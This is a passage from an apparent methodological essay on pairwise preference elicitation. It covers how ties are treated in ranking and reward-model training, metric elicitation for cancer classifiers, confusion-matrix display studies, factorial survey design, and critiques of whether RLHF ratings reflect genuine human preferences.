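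Lee discards ties in the main analysis and tests two alternatives in an appendix. The margin is the distance between a model's share of the votes and 50%. At the tenth percentile, it was 13.3 points when ties were dropped, 10.5 when they counted as half-votes, and 9.3 when they counted against one model. Lee estimates that a study would need 186, 300 and 385 judgments respectively for a 90% chance of detecting these margins. In the main results, the margin with ties dropped is 8.2 points instead of 13.3, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

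Lee concludes that dropping ties is the best case for detecting a difference. The comparison with half-votes is misleading, however, because it uses the same formula for every treatment of ties. The formula gives the required number of judgments as about $2.63/\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is the margin as a fraction. In the survey about the two tools, dropping ties gives a margin of 0.143, which requires 129 decisive answers. Since 30% of people tie, the agency would need about 184 respondents to get them. Counting ties as half-votes gives a margin of 0.1, for which the formula gives 263 respondents. But scores that include half-votes vary less than scores made up only of whole votes, and adjusting for this lowers the requirement to 184, so the difference is no harder to detect despite the smaller margin.

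### What a draw between two models means

Ranking systems for language models often use Elo ratings, which come from chess. After each contest, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, by an amount that depends on how surprising the result was. A draw counts as half a win, so it raises the lower-rated player's rating and lowers the higher-rated player's. This makes sense in chess, where a weaker player has to play well to draw with a stronger one.

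A language model can draw with a better one just because the question was easy. If someone asks for the capital of France, both models will probably get it right. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) examined three datasets of votes on pairs of models, in which draws made up 30–40% of contests. Leaving the ratings unchanged after a draw improved predictions of the outcomes by 1–3%, although throwing away a third of the data would normally make predictions worse.

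Draws seem to depend on both the question and how evenly matched the models are. They were 1.37 times as likely on very easy questions and 1.35 times as likely on highly objective ones. The paper suggests that the question matters more, but these ratios don't establish that, because Lee's close pairs had a median tie rate almost twice that of all the pairs. A high tie rate over hundreds of varied questions is therefore some evidence that two models are close, but a single draw on an easy question is very weak evidence.

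The agency's survey could have the same problem. If it described several situations in which the tools might operate, the choice would be harder in some than in others, and an analyst using a model with a single threshold would mistake that difficulty for a small difference in value. The analyst could let the threshold vary with the situation, but would then need more answers.

### Training a reward model on ties

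Developers who train reward models for RLHF also have to decide how to count ties. Many preference datasets have none because raters had to pick a winner. When the data include ties, developers can drop them, give each response a label of 0.5, or train the model to predict a tie as a third outcome.

Let $d$ be the difference between the scores that the reward model gives two responses, and $p$ the probability it assigns to a win for the first. Training on a win for the first response imposes a penalty of $-\log p$, which falls as $p$ rises. With a 0.5/0.5 label, the penalty is

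$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log p - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-p),$$

which is smallest at $p = 0.5$, when the scores are equal. If the data contained 45 wins for one response, 25 for the other and 30 ties, training would settle at $p = 0.6$. This is the half-vote estimate, and it has the same downward bias if raters use a threshold.

A three-way model assigns a separate probability to a tie, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's answer. With the Rao-Kupper formula, a tie still pulls the two scores together, but a win pushes them further apart than in the Bradley-Terry model because the winner has to be better by more than the threshold. If training also estimates the threshold, the 45/25/30 votes give the Rao-Kupper strength of 1.57.

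Neither 0.5/0.5 labels nor a three-way model with one threshold can distinguish a pair that every rater calls equal from one that divides raters evenly. The labels give both pairs $p = 0.5$. The three-way model gives the two responses in each pair equal scores, so it predicts the same share of ties for both pairs. To tell the pairs apart, the model would need a threshold that depends on the prompt or the responses.

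Guo and colleagues developed TODO by applying the Rao-Kupper formula to direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without first building a separate reward model. TODO sets the threshold $\alpha$ by hand, usually at 0.5, instead of estimating it from the data. With the 45/25/30 votes, a threshold of 0.5 gives a strength of about 1.5, while 0.1 gives about 1.4, which is lower than the half-vote estimate. In their tests, performance changed little for thresholds between 0.1 and 0.8 in most cases, but at 1.2 training failed on three of four datasets.

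The experiments used two small language models, trained on sets of 20,000 comparisons, up to 30% of them ties. Most of the comparisons came from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had scored the responses, and two responses with the same score counted as tied. Ordinary DPO treated one of the tied responses as the winner, so the experiments don't compare the three-way model with labeling ties 0.5/0.5 or dropping them.

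The table shows the average scores of one of the models, Mistral-7B, on six tests of language understanding and reasoning.

| Share of ties in the training data | Ordinary DPO | TODO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.24 | 71.02 |
| 10% | 70.58 | 71.06 |
| 20% | 70.78 | 71.17 |
| 30% | 65.57 | 67.37 |

TODO did better in every row, but its advantage was largest when the data contained no ties. The threshold also changes how the model learns from ordinary wins, and only that effect could explain the improvement in that row. Guo and colleagues attribute part of TODO's success to learning from tied responses, but the small differences at 10% and 20% ties offer little support for this.

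Their test with human votes is more relevant. They trained the same model on votes from Chatbot Arena and measured how often it predicted the preferred response in pairs that were not tied. When 17% of the training data were ties, TODO was right 78.47% of the time and ordinary DPO 76.33%. Without ties, the figures were 76.80% and 77.47%. Ties therefore seem to have helped TODO and slightly hurt DPO, as one would expect if a forced winner adds noise. On the UltraFeedback data, however, adding ties lowered TODO's accuracy from 77.20% to 76.40%. That test used 1,500 pairs, so each percentage has a standard error of about 1 point, and differences this small could be due to chance.

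## Building a comparison survey and testing its format

Someone designing a new survey can choose the display, the possible answers and the order of the questions to suit each other, whereas a developer who trains a model on existing votes has to accept whatever answers the raters could give. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2018) describes metric elicitation, a system that combines all three choices. It was designed for classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into classes such as "cancer" and "no cancer". A person compares pairs of classifiers that make different mistakes, and her choices show how much worse she considers a missed cancer than a false alarm. The system turns these choices into a metric, a formula that scores any classifier by her priorities.

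### Mistakes out of 100 patients

A confusion matrix counts how often a classifier is right and wrong in each class. The table shows two invented systems that examined the same 100 patients, 35 of whom had cancer.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Had cancer, system raised an alarm | 27 | 30 |
| Had cancer, system missed it | 8 | 5 |
| No cancer, system raised a false alarm | 6 | 11 |
| No cancer, system raised no alarm | 59 | 54 |

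System A is right about 86 patients and system B about 84, so someone who counts all mistakes equally prefers A. But B misses three fewer cancers, in exchange for five more false alarms. Let $w$, between 0 and 1, be the weight of a miss and $1-w$ the weight of a false alarm. System B is better if

$$3w > 5(1-w), \quad\text{or}\quad w > 0.625.$$

A choice between A and B therefore shows on which side of 0.625 the person's weight lies.

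### Halving the range

The simplest search method is to choose each new pair so that its balancing point is in the middle of the remaining range. For example, a person who considers one miss as bad as four false alarms has a weight of 0.8.

| Fewer misses | More false alarms | Balancing point | She chooses | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.5 | Fewer misses | 0.5 to 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.75 | Fewer misses | 0.75 to 1 |
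| 2 | 14 | 0.875 | Fewer false alarms | 0.75 to 0.875 |
| 3 | 13 | 0.8125 | Fewer false alarms | 0.75 to 0.8125 |
| 7 | 25 | 0.78125 | Fewer misses | 0.78125 to 0.8125 |

Each answer halves the range, so five are enough to place her weight between 0.78 and 0.81. But the search never returns to a half it has ruled out. If she misclicks on the first question and answers the rest correctly, it ends just below 0.5, as if she considered a miss slightly less serious than a false alarm.

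Hiranandani and colleagues search for a cut-off instead. Their classifier estimates each patient's probability $p$ of having cancer and raises an alarm if $p$ is high enough. Raising an alarm risks a false one, with an expected loss of $(1-p)(1-w)$, while not raising one risks a miss, with an expected loss of $pw$. The alarm is worth raising when $p$ is at least $1-w$, so someone with a weight of 0.8 should want an alarm for every patient with at least a 20% chance of cancer. Finding the cut-off she prefers therefore reveals her weight.

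Their algorithm takes five evenly spaced cut-offs, including both ends of the remaining range, and asks her to compare each one with the next. She likes the systems more as the cut-off approaches her favourite and less as it moves past it, so her four answers determine which half of the range to keep. This takes more questions than the simple search, but it also works for some metrics that are not weighted sums.

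The algorithm's mathematical guarantee assumes that people always answer correctly unless the two systems are very close in value. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this assumption with the Bradley-Terry model. In that model, people can answer wrongly even when the difference is large, so an early mistake is a real danger.

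Close pairs cause a different problem, because people may answer wrongly when two systems differ in value by less than some threshold. The guarantee limits the error in the final weight to the sum of two terms. One shrinks as the search continues, but the other grows with the square root of that threshold, and further questions don't reduce it. Close pairs are also hard to avoid, because the systems being compared become more alike as the search narrows the range.

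Hiranandani and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated respondents and recovered their weights almost exactly. Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues (2025), in *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation*, extended the approach to factors such as a system's price or speed, again with synthetic data. Simulated respondents have exact weights because programmers assign them, so these tests can't show whether real people have exact weights.

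### When a person has no exact weight

Suppose a respondent is sure that the weight of a miss is between 0.55 and 0.70, but can't say where in that range it falls. She therefore considers a miss as bad as 1.2 to 2.3 false alarms. In the simple search, she chooses fewer misses at 0.5 and fewer false alarms at 0.75. The third question, the choice between systems A and B, balances at 0.625, which is within her range, so she has no preference.

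If the survey forces her to choose, the result depends on what she does when she is unsure. If she always chooses fewer misses, the search ends between 0.69 and 0.72. If she always chooses fewer false alarms, it ends between 0.53 and 0.56. If she picks at random, it can end in either range or anywhere between them. At the midpoints of the two ranges, a miss is as bad as 2.4 or 1.2 false alarms, respectively. Either result looks as precise as the one for the person who had an exact weight.

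If the survey includes an "equal" option, the search can look for both edges of her undecided range. She answers "equal" at 0.625, so the lower edge is between 0.5 and 0.625 and the upper edge is between 0.625 and 0.75. Two more questions about each edge place the lower one between 0.53 and 0.56 and the upper one between 0.69 and 0.72. This takes seven questions instead of five and gives a range of about 0.55 to 0.70.

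This range is only useful if "equal" means that she can't rank the systems. She might instead say "equal" because she doesn't notice small differences, which the researcher can check by doubling the differences. A system that misses six fewer cancers and raises ten more false alarms doubles system B's differences but has the same balancing point. Her undecided range should shrink by about half if she was overlooking small differences, but stay the same if she has no exact weight.

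### Making a confusion matrix readable

Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*, studied how well people without technical training understand confusion matrices, using data on an algorithm that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. In a survey of 102 people, 98% had trouble with terms such as "false positive", 54% didn't know in which direction to read the table, and 45% confused its layers, for example by counting everyone with a high-risk label when the question was about only those who had also reoffended.

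The researchers then randomly assigned 483 people to one of five displays and asked them 11 factual questions. People who saw the standard matrix got 6.65 right on average. Replacing the technical terms with plain labels such as "labeled high risk" and "re-offended" raised the average by 1.54. It also raised agreement that the display was easy to understand from 2.91 to 5.12 on a seven-point scale.

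The other three displays also used the plain labels, so the researchers compared them with the plainly labelled matrix. A flow chart, with arrows from the system's label to what the person actually did, added another 0.73 correct answers. A bar chart added 0.39 and a tree diagram 0.02, but neither gain was statistically significant. The evidence for the flow chart is much weaker than the evidence for the labels. Its advantage was significant at the 5% level but would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing three displays, and the flow chart didn't differ significantly from the bar chart.

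The first user study of metric elicitation adapted two of these displays. Hiranandani (2021) describes it in detail in *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications*, and Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) give a shorter account in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*. Each screen showed two confusion matrices side by side, with a button under each that read "I prefer this one". The researchers showed each matrix as both a flow chart and a bar chart because they expected two views of the same information to help more than a single view. They also converted all counts to patients out of 100 and added totals, such as the number of people with cancer, to make the systems easier to compare.

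The earlier experiment, by Shen and colleagues, measured what people understood and how easy they found it. Hiranandani calls the flow chart the most preferred display in that experiment, but people rated it no easier than the plainly labelled matrix. The experiment also didn't test the two charts together, or whether either one changes which system people choose.

### Ten people and their weights

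The study recruited ten people aged 25 to 28, all of whom had studied at graduate level. Five had no experience with machine learning. They first answered factual questions about the display and a practice question where one system made more mistakes of both kinds. They then chose which computer system they would want their doctor to use for cancer diagnosis, while the software searched for their weight. Each round used at most three comparisons, and the search stopped when the range was 0.05 or narrower. Starting from a range of 0 to 1, that takes five rounds, or at most 15 comparisons.

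Everyone's estimated weight implied that a miss was worse than a false alarm, but the ratio varied widely. A miss was about twice as bad for two people, six or seven times as bad for six, and 31 times as bad for two. The highest ratio is very imprecise. An interval of 0.03 around its weight covers ratios from 20 to 63 false alarms per miss, while the same interval around the lowest weight covers only 1.7 to 1.9. A search that halves the range of weights therefore gives the least precise ratios for people who care most about misses.

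To test the weights, the researchers asked each person 15 more questions with randomly chosen pairs and checked how often the estimated formula predicted the answer. The formula was right 91% of the time on average. It predicted all 15 answers for three people, and its lowest score for any one person was 73%.

Hiranandani, Ali and colleagues acknowledge that they had nothing to compare this result with. A rough calculation suggests that much simpler rules would have done about as well. The researchers drew the test systems at random from a circle of possible error patterns, so in about half the pairs one system should have been better on both kinds of mistake, and any sensible weight would predict the answer. For someone who considers a miss seven times as bad as a false alarm, the rule "always choose fewer misses" would give the right answer in about 95% of randomly drawn pairs, and counting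 all mistakes equally would give it in about 80%. A stricter test would use only pairs that trade misses against false alarms, with balancing points near the person's estimated weight.

In interviews afterwards, all ten said that missing a cancer was the worse mistake, but nobody could say with full confidence how much worse. They found comparing two systems easier than naming a number. The researchers take this as support for their method, since it produces a number that people can't give themselves. But we would expect these answers just as much if people had no exact number in mind and the search created one from their forced choices.

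Neither account of the study mentions an option to rate the two choices as equal, which might have helped with the close comparisons that participants found hard. One person said that it was difficult to choose when the numbers were really close. The researchers also noticed people taking longer over close pairs, but didn't record the times.

### Guidelines from the study

Hiranandani's thesis ends the study with nine guidelines, some of which concern the numbers on the screen. Rounding to patients out of 100 sometimes made two different systems look identical, or made them differ in only one kind of mistake, so the thesis recommends counts out of a larger number. It also recommends smoothing the set of available systems, because a small dataset has only a limited number of distinct error patterns. An optional button could show percentages within each group, such as the share of cancer patients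 whose cancer the system missed.

After a few rounds, participants looked only at the flow charts, and some looked only at the misses and false alarms. The thesis therefore also suggests dropping the bar charts and perhaps showing only the mistakes. It suggests replacing "labelled as high risk" with "predicted as high risk", because some people took "labelled" to mean that the patient really had cancer. It also suggests reversing the flow chart so that it starts with the patients' true condition, which is the same for both systems.

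The remaining guidelines are to time each answer, describe the consequences of each mistake, and ask people to guess how much worse a miss is. The guess would provide the missing baseline, since the search is worth doing only if the weight it produces predicts people's choices better than their own guess does.

Several of these changes could also affect people's answers. Larger counts make a difference look bigger, describing the emotional burden of a false alarm may make people care more about false alarms, and showing only mistakes hides how many patients each system gets right. The study can't show whether any of these changes affected the answers, because all ten people saw the same format.

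### What ten people cannot show

All ten thought misses were worse, but even if they had been a random sample, almost a third of the population could still disagree (at 95% confidence). A random sample of ten also has an 11% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up a fifth of the population. These ten were close in age and education, so the sample could easily have left out such a group.

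Some groups of people have opposite priorities. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025) sorted participants into five clusters by how they valued seven measures of a job-matching system. Two clusters put a relatively high value on avoiding false alarms and a low value on avoiding misses, and two others did the opposite.

A survey can ask many people one question each and estimate how opinion is spread, instead of searching for a few people's weights. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) did this in Finland with a sample designed to represent the adult population. Of 5,058 people invited to the version about air travel, 772 completed it. Each read about automated screening that produced between 1 and 30 false alarms, a number chosen at random, and had to prioritise either catching criminals or protecting innocent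 passengers' privacy. The researchers converted each answer into an interval. For example, someone who saw 12 false alarms and put security first would presumably accept at least 12. From these intervals, they estimated how many false alarms the public would tolerate.

This design prevents one early slip from ruining the rest of a search. But it gives only a very wide range for each person, and it works only if people react to the number they saw. The two answers described general priorities, so someone might put security first whether the screening produced 3 false alarms or 30. The survey also used computer-generated passport photos to humanise the passengers. The photos may have helped people imagine the situation, but they are another part of the format that could affect answers.

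### Testing three features at once

Researchers can measure how a survey's format affects answers by randomly assigning each person to one version. The agency could vary three features of its questions about the two tools: whether they use a chart or text, whether they give exact figures, and whether they include an "equal" option. Testing every combination, which is called a factorial design, requires 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions.

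The design is efficient because every respondent helps test all three features. To measure the effect of charts, the agency compares everyone who saw a chart with everyone who read text. Half of each group saw figures and, separately, half had an equal option, so neither feature can explain a difference between the groups.

Suppose half of the people who read text choose tool 1, and the agency wants to detect a 10-point shift. By convention, it accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference that isn't there and wants an 80% chance of finding one that is. The true difference must then be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times its standard error. With $n$ people in each group, the standard error is about $\sqrt{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5/n}$, so

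$$n \approx \frac{2.8^2 \times 2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.10^2} = 392.$$

The agency needs about 390 people who see a chart and 390 who read text. It also tests the other two features on the same 780 or so people, with about 98 seeing each of the eight versions.

An interaction is harder to detect than an average effect of the same size. If charts shift the answers by 15 points without figures but only 5 points with them, the average effect and the interaction are both 10 points. To measure the interaction, the agency has to estimate the effect of charts separately in each half of the sample and subtract one estimate from the other. Each estimate is noisier because it uses half as many people, and subtracting them adds the noise together. The standard error is twice as large as for the average effect, so the sample must be four times as large to give the same precision.

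| Size of the effect | People per level of a feature | Total for all three features | Total for an interaction of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | about 175 | about 350 | about 1,400 |
| 10 points | about 390 | about 780 | about 3,100 |
| 5 points | about 1,570 | about 3,140 | about 12,500 |

The effect of removing numbers may depend on whether the comparison is shown as a chart or as text. A bar without numbers still shows how big a difference is, but a sentence without numbers has to use a word such as "slightly", so readers of the text lose more information than readers of the chart. If the agency can't test for this interaction, it should compare fewer versions instead of assuming that the effects add up.

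These numbers assume that everyone picks a tool. If 30% of the people offered an "equal" option choose it, and the agency compares only the people who picked a tool, it needs about 460 people per level instead of 390. It should also report how many people answered "equal" with each display, because a chart might change who picks a tool as well as which tool they pick.

Asking each person about several pairs reduces the number of people needed, but ten answers from one person provide less information than one answer each from ten people. If the correlation between a person's answers is 0.3, about 145 people answering ten questions each provide as much information as 390 answering one. Varying the figures across pairs also lets the agency see whether a format makes people less sensitive to those figures, as graphs did in the reactor experiments.

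A test can find no effect even when the format changes people's choices. With 390 people per level, the margin of error is about 7 points. Under the logit formula, with sensitivity to accuracy fixed at 0.2 per point, a 7-point shift in either direction from an even split would change the value of one point of accuracy from 2 points of gap to either 1.5 or 3.1. If the agency needs a more precise weight, it needs a larger test.

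### Checks to build into the questionnaire

The factorial test compares groups. A few extra questions can help to explain how individuals arrive at their answers.

| Check | What people see | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Identical pair | Two tools with the same accuracy and gap | Preferences without a reason, or a habit of clicking on one side |
| Clearly better option | 90% accuracy and a 2-point gap against 86% and a 10-point gap | Inattention or a confusing display |
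| Repeated question | An earlier pair with the sides swapped | How stable the answers are |
| Follow-up after "equal" | A question about why they chose it | Indifference, indecision, lack of knowledge or refusal to trade |

If respondents must choose between two identical options, their answers should split evenly between left and right. If they can also answer that the two are equal, most careful readers should do so, since they can see that the figures match. Many people in taste tests did not choose that answer, however. The identical pair should come late in the survey, because people who spot it may start to treat the other questions as tricks.

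A comparison in which one tool is clearly better can be used to estimate how many people are clicking at random. If 6% of people choose the worse tool, about 12% are probably answering at random, because half of all random answers will be right. The agency should compare this figure between formats before it removes anyone. If more people fail with charts than with text, the chart may be hard to read. Dropping those who failed would hide the problem and leave two groups that are no longer comparable.

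A repeated question can separate two causes of an even split between the tools. Nearly everyone should give the same answer twice if half the respondents firmly prefer each tool, but only about half should if everyone picks at random. Because the sides are swapped the second time, people who always click on the left will switch tools. Some people will remember their first answer and repeat it, so the two questions should be far apart. In a search like the one for the weight of a miss, repeating the first question at the end also catches a mistaken first answer, which would have sent the search into the wrong half of the range.

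The follow-up should offer separate answers for "they are equally good", "I can't decide", "I don't know enough" and "I don't want to trade one for the other". People who say the tools are equally good can then take the small-improvement test. Some people may learn to avoid choosing "equal" because the follow-up makes it take longer than choosing either tool. The agency can prevent this by asking a question of the same length after every answer, such as how sure people are of their choice.

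## Whether the answers can stand for human values

Suppose the agency runs its factorial test and finds that 50% of people choose tool 1 when they see a chart and 60% when they read text. Both versions give the same figures, and people understood both. The chart answers imply that one point of accuracy is worth two points of gap, while the text answers imply that it is worth about four. The agency could average the two estimates, pick one or distrust both, and the right choice depends on what respondents had in mind before they read the question.

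### Three explanations of conflicting answers

Researchers often assume, perhaps correctly, that people have one stable preference, which every format measures with some error. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) notes that models of human choice usually treat a reversed answer as noise, with little examination of why the person reversed it.

People may instead have several partial preferences, with different questions bringing out different ones. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues end their paper with the example of a lottery. Winning is a better result than losing, but buying the ticket was a bad decision either way. These judgments don't conflict, and knowing both is more informative than knowing only one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest deliberately collecting several sets of comparisons so that an algorithm can combine what each one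 reveals.

People may have had no preference until they were asked. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, which found that on several political issues, people's answers correlated only weakly with their answers to the same questions at another time.

Asking the same people again can help separate these explanations. In an invented example, each respondent compares the two tools four times, several weeks apart, twice with a chart and twice with text. The table shows how often two answers from one person should match.

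| | Same format twice | Chart and text |
|---|---|---|
| One stable preference, with slips in 10% of answers | 82% | 82% |
| Partial preferences that favour different tools in 30% of people, with the same slips | 82% | 63% |
| No preference, with random answers | 50% | 50% |

But random slips and random answers can't explain why the chart and the text produced different totals in a large sample, so something must have pushed people in a particular direction. Some respondents may have a stable preference but misread the chart's axis the same way each time. Their answers would follow the pattern in the second row, as would those of people who had no preference and chose the taller bar both times.

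Further tests can distinguish these cases. If people misread the axis, explaining it should make their answers agree more closely, just as telling students the usual range of distortion removed the reversal between the CD players. If they chose the taller bar, their choice should change when the researcher redraws the axis. If they have a partial preference for fairness, it should remain after the axis is redrawn and appear in their answers to related questions.

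It is harder to compare general priorities with reactions to particular cases. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) examines how the priorities people state relate to what they reward in AI responses. The study was observational, and people's feedback partly reflected the tasks and responses they happened to encounter. The paper therefore proposes an experiment that would vary the features of the responses independently and ask people for both kinds of preference, on the same dimensions, before they rate anything.

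### Do raters have preferences about AI responses?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that RLHF developers have worked hard on combining people's answers without first checking that the answers are preferences. They sort answers into four types. A non-attitude comes from someone who has no view but answers anyway, and developers should drop it or give it less weight. For a constructed preference, in Slovic's sense, developers should improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously. A measurement artefact comes from a fault such as a confusing task, which developers should fix. Only a genuine preference is ready to use for training.

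They are concerned about value-laden judgments, such as whether a response is harmful or politically neutral. They accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and they don't want to abandon RLHF.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a more elaborate statistical model, which could absorb the inconsistency by, for example, giving each rater a separate noise level, would treat empty responses and responses that depend on wording as the same kind of noise, differing only in amount. Developers learn nothing about values from an empty response, but they learn something from one that depends on wording, as long as the wording stays fixed.

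Ghafouri and colleagues drew their evidence from two existing datasets. In one, PRISM, people scored language models' responses during live conversations. In 44 cases, the same person scored identical responses to identical prompts at least 15 points apart. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

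These examples show that large inconsistencies happen, but the researchers picked the cases because they were inconsistent, and they acknowledge that this rules out an estimate of how common non-attitudes are. They also report that the type of content strongly predicted the classification, but content was one of the criteria they used to classify the cases. They matched the prompt, the response and the model, but not the rest of the conversation. A stock greeting may deserve a lower score when it interrupts a discussion than when it opens one.

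The paper's broader figures for PRISM are less reliable. It reports that 136 of 683 pairs with similar prompts (19.9%) were inconsistent, but only 65 of the 136 had identical responses. Where the responses differed, different scores may be justified, since a rater who gives a good response 90 and a bad one 40 is not being inconsistent. In an appendix, the same similarity threshold applied to a larger pool of 43,933 pairs gives an inconsistent share of 54.9%.

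The second dataset, PluriHarms, is a better test of how wording affects ratings. About 90 to 100 people rated each of three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent. In 16.7% of these comparisons, a person's two harm ratings differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale.

| | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | Differed by more than 30 points |
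|---|---|---|---|
| Executives' education | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Manipulating a nuclear reactor | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Many people changed their rating of the request about the app, but the changes cancelled out, so the average barely moved. The changes in the reactor ratings did not cancel out, so collecting more ratings would not remove the difference. Developers should worry most about this kind of inconsistency. However, a single researcher judged which requests were equivalent, and the two about the reactor were not quite the same. One referred to ignoring alarms and the other to maximising power output, which could sound like a legitimate goal.

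### Is an inconsistent rater a bad one?

Ghafouri and colleagues also claim that inconsistency biases the overall verdict. They measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, and divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. People below the median on this ratio gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. The paper reports that removing the less consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

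This ratio may not measure inconsistency. Someone who gives 90 to every request about weapons and 10 to every request about cooking has a ratio of zero. Someone who gives 10 to a question about museum swords and 90 to a request for help with a bomb has a high ratio, but may have read the requests more carefully. Judging by topic would also explain the higher harm ratings, since people who do it mark harmless questions on alarming topics as harmful. Filtering by this ratio could therefore remove the raters who read most carefully. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering would improve a reward model.

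They also ran their own survey of 15 people, who each rated the harm of two pairs of requests. The requests in each pair differed only in wording. Ratings shifted by an average of 17.7 points between wordings, and one of the two shifts was statistically significant (p = 0.025).

This survey is very weak evidence that wording matters. Two pairs can't represent rewordings in general, and a p-value of 0.025 only just meets the usual standard after a correction for running two tests. The paper reports that about 13% of participants, or two people, changed a rating by 15 points or more, but the share in a larger population could be anywhere from about 2% to 40%. The 13% figure is also hard to reconcile with an average shift of 17.7 points, which would require enormous shifts from those two people or shifts of nearly 15 points from most of the others. The paper also states that the survey was not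 designed as a controlled experiment. The PluriHarms results are much better evidence.

### Preference collection as survey research

In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue that RLHF is partly survey research, because it gathers and combines people's judgments, and partly content moderation, because it decides what a system may say. They studied OpenAI's public documents from 2017 onwards and compared RLHF practice with the standards of both fields.

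They find that RLHF falls short as survey research in four areas. Developers don't establish that a question measures what they want it to measure, or define the population that the raters are supposed to represent. The other two weaknesses are in how developers combine and interpret the answers. Developers also tell raters in advance what good behaviour means, and then filter out or merge disagreements, so a reward model trained on the result may largely reflect those instructions. As content moderation, RLHF builds its rules into the system, where outsiders can't easily examine them.

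D'Alonzo and colleagues call for much stronger transparency and scrutiny. The survey methodologist Stephanie Eckman (2024) proposes publishing the order of the items, the training materials, the raters' characteristics and screenshots of what raters saw. She also suggests weighting the answers to match the population. Screenshots would let outsiders spot many features that can change answers, such as a missing "equal" option, although only an experiment can measure their effects.

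Checking whether raters are consistent need not cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between, which adds $250 to a $5,000 budget in their example. But researchers can't use repeated items to detect that raters understand a word differently. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both will look consistent. To find such differences, researchers have to ask raters what they meant.

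### Choosing between two answers

Stated preferences are fragile, but observed behaviour can't replace them here because nobody shops for a tool that decides who gets public help. Behaviour also depends on presentation. The students who picked the larger chocolate were making a real choice, and the comparison still affected it. Anyone who wants the public's view of the two tools has to ask for it, and then needs a standard for choosing between conflicting answers.

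One natural standard is to trust the answer people give when they have more information. Philosophers sometimes speak of "informed" or "laundered" preferences, meaning what people would want without ignorance or mistakes. The standard works well for the dinnerware sets, where people who saw both sets stopped undervaluing the larger one.

Someone has to choose what information respondents get and how to present it. Telling them how many people tool 1 wrongly refuses will push them away from it, and telling them how many more decisions it gets right will push them toward it. Nobody can read everything relevant, so there is no complete and neutral briefing. A researcher can still correct one specific mistake and see whether the conflict between the chart and text answers disappears. The agency could also have supporters of each tool write a briefing and give both briefings to every respondent.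 If the chart and the text still produce different answers, ignorance of those facts is probably not the cause, and more information of the same kind won't resolve the conflict.

Agreement across formats is a second possible standard. If most people choose tool 1 whether they see a chart, text or counts, the result doesn't depend on any one format. But several formats can share a bias. If every version of the Moral Machine's gender dilemma had forced a choice, even a hundred versions would have hidden the wish to ignore gender. Researchers can address this by choosing formats that should bias answers in opposite directions, such as one chart whose accuracy axis starts at 0 and another whose axis starts at 85. If people rank the tools the same way with both charts, the axis is unlikely to explain the ranking. Disagreement between formats also doesn't prove that an answer is worthless, since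 a forced choice and a question with an "equal" option measure different things.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) looks at whether people's answers are stable over time. It describes a study that repeated six comparisons between kidney patients across five sessions. The researchers shuffled the order of the two patients and of their features each time.

Judging answers by their stability counts against people who have changed their minds for good reasons. Someone who thinks about kidney allocation for a month may well reach a better view. Stable answers can also be wrong, since a person who never thinks about the question may repeat the same mistake five times. The order of the answers can help distinguish learning from noise. A person who chooses patient A twice and then patient B three times may have changed her mind, but a person who alternates between them probably hasn't settled on a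 view.

A single comparison is weak evidence that someone's answers reflect their values. If each comparison appears once in each of five sessions, someone who picks between the two options at random has a 31% chance of switching no more than once on a given comparison, but about a 0.1% chance of doing so on all six. Even then, a lasting change might come from a news story or fatigue, so the researcher should also ask what prompted it.

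The last standard is to show people both versions and ask which answer they stand by. This is very appealing when people hold partial preferences, because they can decide which should take priority. A respondent who leans towards saving women can say that she still wants cars to ignore gender. Eriksson and Simpson tried this with their questions about wealth, and a majority endorsed the more unequal ratio both times.

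But asking people to choose between their own answers is another trade-off question, with its own format. They may stick with their most recent answer or pick whichever one sounds wiser. Researchers can reduce these effects by randomising the order, allowing "neither" and asking again later, but they can't remove them all. An endorsed answer still has an advantage over the original ones, because the person gave it with both considerations in mind and can explain it to others. If 57% endorse one answer and 43% the other, researchers should conclude that people disagree.

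Which of the four standards works depends on the cause of the conflict. Information helps when people lack knowledge, and endorsement helps when their preferences compete. If people had no view, endorsement may create one, which is useful only if the agency discloses this.

### When answers should depend on the situation

Some changes in people's answers reflect differences in the facts of the case rather than in the format. Someone may care more about bias when a system helps to set prison sentences than when it sets mortgage rates, and can defend this by pointing to the consequences of a wrong decision. Switching from a chart to text leaves the facts the same.

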